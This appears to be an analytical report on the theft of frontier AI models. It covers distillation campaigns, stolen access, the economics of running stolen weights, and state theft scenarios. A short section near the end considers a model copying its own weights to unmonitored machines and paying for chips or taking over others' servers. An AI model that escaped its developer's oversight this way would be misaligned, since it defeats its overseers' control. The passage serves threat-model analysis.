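On 8 September 2026, the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency), CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

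The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to their own work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale mainly shows how much the companies wanted the answers. Measuring how much the answers helped would require comparing the resulting models with versions trained without them.

The advisory says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot can't have had long to collect it, because Fable 5 was still new when US government restrictions took it offline for 18 days in June, and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. The data therefore probably went into the last stages of training, which shape how a model reasons and carries out tasks.

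Some details in the advisory seem inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but it lists GPT-5 among the sources, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and query without an account.

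These slips don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's detailed figures support. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies and favours tighter export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. China rejects the accusation, and its foreign ministry has called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

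The agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. They also suggest slightly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A developer can alter only the answers its own servers produce, not those from a copy run by someone else who has the weights.

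### How the three routes compare

| Route | What the thief takes | Who pays for the chips | How victims notice | What the thief ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Whoever runs the copy | The file appears in public, or the answers match the original's | A permanent copy that gets no updates |
| Access | A key or an account | The account's owner, another business or the developer | Unexpected spending and unfamiliar traffic | The developer's current model, until someone cancels the access |
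| Answers | Training data | The distiller pays for access, often at a discount, and for training and running its own model | Repetitive prompts from linked accounts | A different model that the distiller can update and sell |

A criminal who wants quick money can avoid most of the costs of stolen weights by selling stolen access instead. The seller doesn't need to rent chips or find enough customers to keep them busy. A few stolen keys can support a small service, and the seller owes no rent if it closes for a week.

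Distillation also gives an AI company a model built to its own design, which its engineers know how to run. The company can advertise that model and publish its weights, as Moonshot did with K3, whereas an operator of stolen weights would have to hide where its model came from.

Distillation is therefore the only one of the three routes that clearly leads to a product a company can sell openly and on a large scale. How much of Moonshot's or Alibaba's income comes from distilled answers is unknown, since both companies also do a lot of their own research.

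### When "theft" means distillation

The best-known accusations that China has stolen American AI are about collecting models' answers, though headlines can give the impression that somebody has copied the weights. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused mostly China-based groups of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the campaigns consisted of questioning the models through large numbers of proxy accounts.

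The language used to describe model theft has been confusing for years. Just Security, a website on national security law, reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek "exfiltrating" data through OpenAI's API. In security, that word usually means smuggling files out of a network, but an API provides a model's answers, not its weights. Just Security also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, describing "theft via distillation".

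Distillation can be legitimate. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash as an example and noted that academics often distil commercial models for research. The objection to the Chinese campaigns is that the companies used false accounts and broke the developers' terms to train competing models.

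### The missing case

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. The LLaMA leak came closest, but Meta was already giving that model to researchers. The model stolen from NovelAI was far smaller than the leading language models at the time, and Mistral described Miqu, which also leaked, as an old model.

The difficulty of making money from stolen weights could explain this. A criminal group that can sell stolen access for a profit has little reason to steal weights it can't afford to run. This explanation works less well for states and large companies, which have chips and could use a model themselves.

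Good protection could also explain it. The known leaks came from places that were hard to control: a small company's code repositories, a download open to many researchers, and a customer's copy. Leading developers keep their best models on fewer, better-guarded machines, but outsiders can't tell how many attempts have failed.

Such thefts may also have happened without becoming public. Suppose, for illustration, that developers would find nine in ten public services running stolen weights but only one in ten private copies. The lack of known cases would then cut the odds that a particular public service exists by 90%, but the odds of a particular private copy by only 10%. Public sellers of stolen frontier models are therefore probably rare or absent, but the lack of known cases is very weak evidence about whether intelligence agencies hold private copies.

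An attacker used a key stolen from METR for three weeks without being noticed, even though METR's account recorded every token. If someone ran a copy of the weights on their own chips, the developer would have no record of that use.

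## Who can profit in spite of the running costs

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that running costs are becoming so large that weights are less worth stealing. His argument applies to thieves who want to use a model on a large scale, but much less to a state that already has the chips it needs, and hardly at all to someone who only wants to ask a few questions.

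### Ord's argument

Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them with more computation. OpenAI's o1 then showed that models could also give better answers by using more computation on each task. It got mathematics problems right more often when it reasoned for longer. Researchers call this inference scaling.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord supposes that training stops growing at about GPT-4's level while developers use 100 times as much computation on each task. A thief would then save only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which was already falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the computation behind every answer. That computation would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model on the same scale as its developer.

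Ord gives a rule of thumb for what the extra computation achieves:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

Spending 100 times as much on inference for each task adds two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference, equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of training. The model then performs as if its developer had trained it with about 25 times as much computation. But the weights don't contain that improvement, so the thief has to pay for it again with every task, and the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks.

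*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on an online forum, similarly argues that such models will be smaller and therefore easier to steal, but of little use to anyone who isn't very wealthy. Its example is OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 to run at full effort on a single puzzle from the ARC-AGI test.

### How much of the cost a thief avoids

Let T be the cost of training a model and I the cost of running it over its life. Someone who trains and runs the model pays T + I, while a thief who runs it equally efficiently pays only I:

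**share of the cost saved by theft = T ÷ (T + I)**

If the thief runs the model less efficiently and pays k times as much for the same work, the theft saves nothing once k × I reaches T + I, which happens when k = 1 + T ÷ I.

| Running cost over the model's life | Share saved by theft | Extra running cost that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| I = 0.1T | 91% | 11 times the developer's |
| I = T | 50% | 2 times |
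| I = 10T | 9% | 1.1 times |
| I = 100T | 1% | 1.01 times |

Ord's argument is stronger than the percentages alone suggest, as the last column shows. When running costs are ten times the training cost, a thief who runs the model 10% less efficiently than its developer has no cost advantage. The hypothetical 32-chip service in "What it costs to run the copy at scale" paid four times the ideal cost per token even with as many customers as it could handle.

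OpenAI's spending could fit the second or third row, depending on what T includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. If T includes all the research, a theft saves about half. But in 2024, the final training runs of released models took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computation. If that share was similar in 2025, and T covers only those runs, I is about ten times T and a theft saves 9%. These are company totals for one year rather than the lifetime costs of one model, so they are only a rough guide.

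The formula also leaves out two things that favour the thief. First, higher running costs reduce the share of the total cost that the thief avoids, but not the amount, so avoiding a $500 million training run still saves $500 million. Second, I depends on how much the thief uses the model, not how much the developer does. Someone who runs a stolen model for a week has a very small I and avoids almost the whole cost of having such a model.

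### How much computation agents use

Running costs have risen greatly since Ord wrote, at least for the heaviest users. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's second report under the same title put the figure at $2,400 in November, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The top researchers use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

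Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user of coding agents, calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that 30 days of his use would have cost $2,180 at list prices. The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than that in a day.

A rival laboratory with 1,000 researchers, each using $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days a year, would use $600 million worth a year at list price. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's list price is profit margin. At that margin, a laboratory that stole the weights would still have to pay about $300 million a year to run the models, comparable to the cost of a very large training run.

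However, these figures measure computation per researcher, while Ord's argument is about computation per task. Part of the increase comes from people giving agents more work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by June 2026, the top 1% of users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using many agents at once.

Each task may also be becoming more expensive, though this is disputed. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord finds moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced is rising exponentially too. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says that most recent gains in reasoning come from using much more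 computation each time the model runs.

A reply reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting more expensive. It finds that the cost of using AI for a task, relative to paying a person to do it, hasn't risen from one leading model to the next. Even when it counts only the tasks that a model can complete for at most a thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons still double about every three months.

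If Ord is right, the newest abilities are also the most expensive to use, and a thief with little money can't afford them. If the reply is right, a task that takes a person ten times as long costs about ten times as much to run and is worth about ten times as much, so the thief's profit margin stays the same. The test with spending limits is good evidence for the reply, because strict limits should have slowed progress a lot if it came mainly from spending more per task. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and costs may grow differently in other fields.

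### Whether training has stopped improving models

Ord's argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) also assumes that training has more or less stopped producing better models. In the October revision, Ord moved this plateau from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and softened his conclusion, saying that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights.

The evidence on the amount of computation is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of in July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5. But Ord points out that Grok 4 didn't seem to perform much better despite the extra training, and calls this inconclusive support for his assumption.

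Anthropic has made progress with much smaller training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more.

This supports Ord's argument only if the weights themselves have stopped improving, and they haven't. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. At that stage the model hasn't yet learned to reason at length, so using more computation on each task can't explain an improvement. Anthropic's loss has kept falling, and so has OpenAI's. Anthropic's weights have improved largely through better methods.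 A thief benefits from those methods without knowing them, while a rival who doesn't know them would have to spend more than the developer did to train an equally good model.

Inference scaling can also make the weights more valuable. In a reply to the forum essay, the writer Gwern argues that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. The developer pays for long, expensive reasoning once, keeps the solutions that worked, and trains the next model to reach them more directly. This shifts cost from I to T in the formula, so a thief avoids a larger share of the total cost.

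Ord also discusses this possibility, and considers its effects less clear than those of spending more on each task after release. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. It played against itself while searching through thousands of possible moves, then learned to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated this process many times. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without it, the rating was still 3,055, about the level of the best human players. A thief of those weights would have had a professional-level player that cost almost nothing to run, and would have had to pay for search only to make it play better. Ord says it is unclear whether repeating this process works as well for language models.

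"Somewhat" therefore seems about right. A thief who wants to operate at a developer's scale must pay much more than in early 2025, but the stolen weights are also worth more than Ord's assumption implies.

### Someone with only a few hard tasks

In the October version, Ord adds that some thieves don't want to run a model at scale and only need it to do very well on a few tasks, such as providing dangerous weapons information. Inference scaling helps them, because they can use an enormous amount of computation on each task and still have a small bill.

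At RAND's $5 per million tokens, an ordinary 1,000-token answer costs half a cent. Applying 100,000 times as much computation to it, Ord's illustrative factor, raises the cost to $500. Twenty such answers would cost $10,000. The hypothetical 32-chip service needed 3.1 million requests a day to break even, and answering all of them this way would cost more than $1.5 billion a day. Ord warns that with present techniques, adding computation often stops helping after some point, although developers keep pushing that point further out.

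Someone who runs stolen weights only for their own use avoids most of the obstacles that a business selling access faces. They don't need to find customers or match competitors' prices, and no outsiders can test the model's answers. Idle chips also matter little, because renting eight B300s for a week costs only about $14,600 at current rates.

The remaining obstacles are stealing the weights, getting a first working copy and finding a machine large enough for it. These fixed costs matter more to a thief with only twenty questions to ask than to any other kind, because that thief can't spread them over many sales as a business can.

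Inference scaling also gives such a user less reason to steal. Ord observes that when extra computation improves performance, more models can reach the level someone needs. Some of those models are free. As a rough illustration, suppose that training computation grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it six times as effective, so that models improve as if training computation grew thirtyfold. By Ord's rule of thumb, someone using an open-weight model that is four months behind could make up the difference by using about five times as much computation on each task, or about 40 times as much if the model is nine months behind.

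A business can't afford to multiply its costs by five, let alone 40, but someone with only twenty questions to ask often can, and would probably find that easier than stealing from a well-guarded company. The rule of thumb that extra computation can make up for a weaker model is crude and fails wherever more computation stops helping, so stolen weights could still matter for a task that free models can't do however much computation they use. That exception is more relevant to the danger of capable models in general than to the value of a particular stolen file.

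### States with their own data centres

A state that runs a stolen model in its own data centres needs no customers, offers no public service and has no cloud provider to inspect its payments. Its engineers can spend months on set-up if they have to.

Running costs are also modest by the standards of a large state. Suppose that 1,000 government researchers each use as much AI as the median researcher at OpenAI. At list prices, this would cost $2.4 million a day. If half of that is margin, the computation itself costs $1.2 million a day, enough to rent about 4,600 B300 chips. Those chips are equivalent to about 11,500 H100s, or about 0.4% of China's computing power, which ChinaTalk counts as 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Even if the state needed four times as much computing power as OpenAI to run the model, it would use less than 2% of that total.

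Memory isn't a serious obstacle either. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading models to take up about 8 TB at 8 bits per weight by December 2026. A single GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory.

Dean also reports two small polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's weights before 2030. In January 2025, ten participants put the chance that the US government would find out within a month at 47% if a state stole them in 2027. The polls covered only a few dozen people, but they suggest that even specialists don't expect such a theft to be obvious.

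### Stealing a model that speeds up research

A state could use a stolen model for translation, programming or analysis, but a free model may do much of this nearly as well. The state would gain more from an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, as in Banerjee's example, where the lagging country gets the full fivefold speed-up.

Developers do keep models that are stronger than the ones they release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts Kaplan published, identifies three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. It is unclear how much any of the three would speed up a thief's research.

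The fivefold speed-up depends on computing power as well as the weights. AI research consists partly of thinking and programming, which a model can do, and partly of experiments, which need chips. A laboratory with fewer chips has to wait longer for results, however good its AI researchers are. If a model makes its developer five times as fast, it may make a thief with less computing power only three times as fast.

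In that case, the developer makes 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in the six months after the theft, the thief makes 18, and a rival without the model makes six. The thief starts with a leading model and falls behind half as fast as that rival, but it still falls behind. To overtake the developer, the thief would need more computing power, better ideas, or a slowdown by the developer. A slowdown is plausible, since Anthropic has just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

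### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario written as a best guess about how AI might develop, describes such a theft in detail. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2, an unreleased model, from the American company OpenBrain in February 2027 and gives it to DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer.

DeepCent gets Agent-2 running and trains it further. But by August 2027, it is progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain has 20%. The supplement by Dean lists each company's assumed research multiplier at several dates. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

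| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's multiplier as a share of OpenBrain's | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

In the *AI 2027* scenario, DeepCent almost catches up with OpenBrain two months after the theft, then falls behind again as OpenBrain builds better models that DeepCent hasn't stolen. The theft still helps, since DeepCent goes from about six months behind in mid-2026 to only two months behind in August 2027. But OpenBrain is moving so fast that two months is a very large gap. By then China is training its own models, with fewer chips.

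In the scenario, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its latest model, and 25% for experiments. A thief with half as many chips could therefore still run a great many AI researchers, but they would have fewer chips for experiments and for training the next model. Russia's spies regularly steal research secrets from American companies, but Russia gains even less because it has no major AI project in which to use them.

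The numbers in the table are assumptions, so they can't show that a real theft would go this way. The result depends heavily on how much computing power the thief can gather. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts that at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million for the whole of China.

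If the Chinese government had combined all those chips in one programme, as it largely does in *AI 2027*, it might have had at least as much computing power as OpenAI in 2025. But the chips belong to many companies with their own customers. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### A model that copies itself

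Banerjee adds that the thief could be the model itself, copying its own weights to machines that its developer doesn't monitor. Dean put the chance that a leading model could do this at less than 1% for December 2026 and 30% a year later, in a scenario with extremely fast progress. The copy would need the same chips as any other operator, and would have to earn money to pay for them or take over other people's servers. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 on eight B300s would cost about $2,100 a day. The copy would have no staff to pay, but current models are uneven at engineering. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, yet Udinmwen reports that they failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code. Those were ordinary tasks inside OpenAI, not tests of self-copying, and the model could avoid much of this work by using free serving engines.

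### Criminal groups and competitors

A criminal group that sells access to a stolen model is in the weakest position to profit, because it needs many customers and could make money more easily from hijacked accounts.

A competitor with data centres can run a stolen model cheaply and avoid recognition by keeping it in-house, but in-house use may be worth little. If the competitor could lawfully buy access to the same model, the theft saves only the developer's profit margin. For the laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that is at most about $300 million a year, and nothing if it runs the model half as efficiently as the developer. The laboratory would also have to trust 1,000 employees not to talk, and a lawsuit or sanctions could cost far more than it saved. Theft is more tempting for a company that the developer refuses to serve, but it can often get part of the benefit through distillation.

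In the table, an obstacle "binds" if it would probably prevent a profit, or a worthwhile gain, on its own.

| Thief | Set-up | Running costs | Chips | Recognition | Market and loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group selling access | Matters | Binds, for lack of customers | Matters | Matters | Binds, because hijacked accounts are cheaper |
| Thief selling the file | Falls on the buyer | Fall on the buyer | Falls on the buyer | Matters if the buyer sells access | Binds, for lack of trust between buyer and seller |
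| Competitor selling a service | Slight | Matter | Slight | Binds | Matters |
| Competitor using the model in-house | Slight | Matter | Slight | Matters, because staff may talk | Matters, because lawful models may be nearly as good |
| State with its own data centres | Slight | Slight | Binds only if it wants to overtake in AI research | Slight | Matters only in a race |
| Someone with a few hard tasks | Binds, without skilled help | Slight | Slight | Slight | Matters only if a free model can do the job |
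| Model that copies itself | Matters | Bind, without an income | Binds | Matters | Matters if it sells its work |
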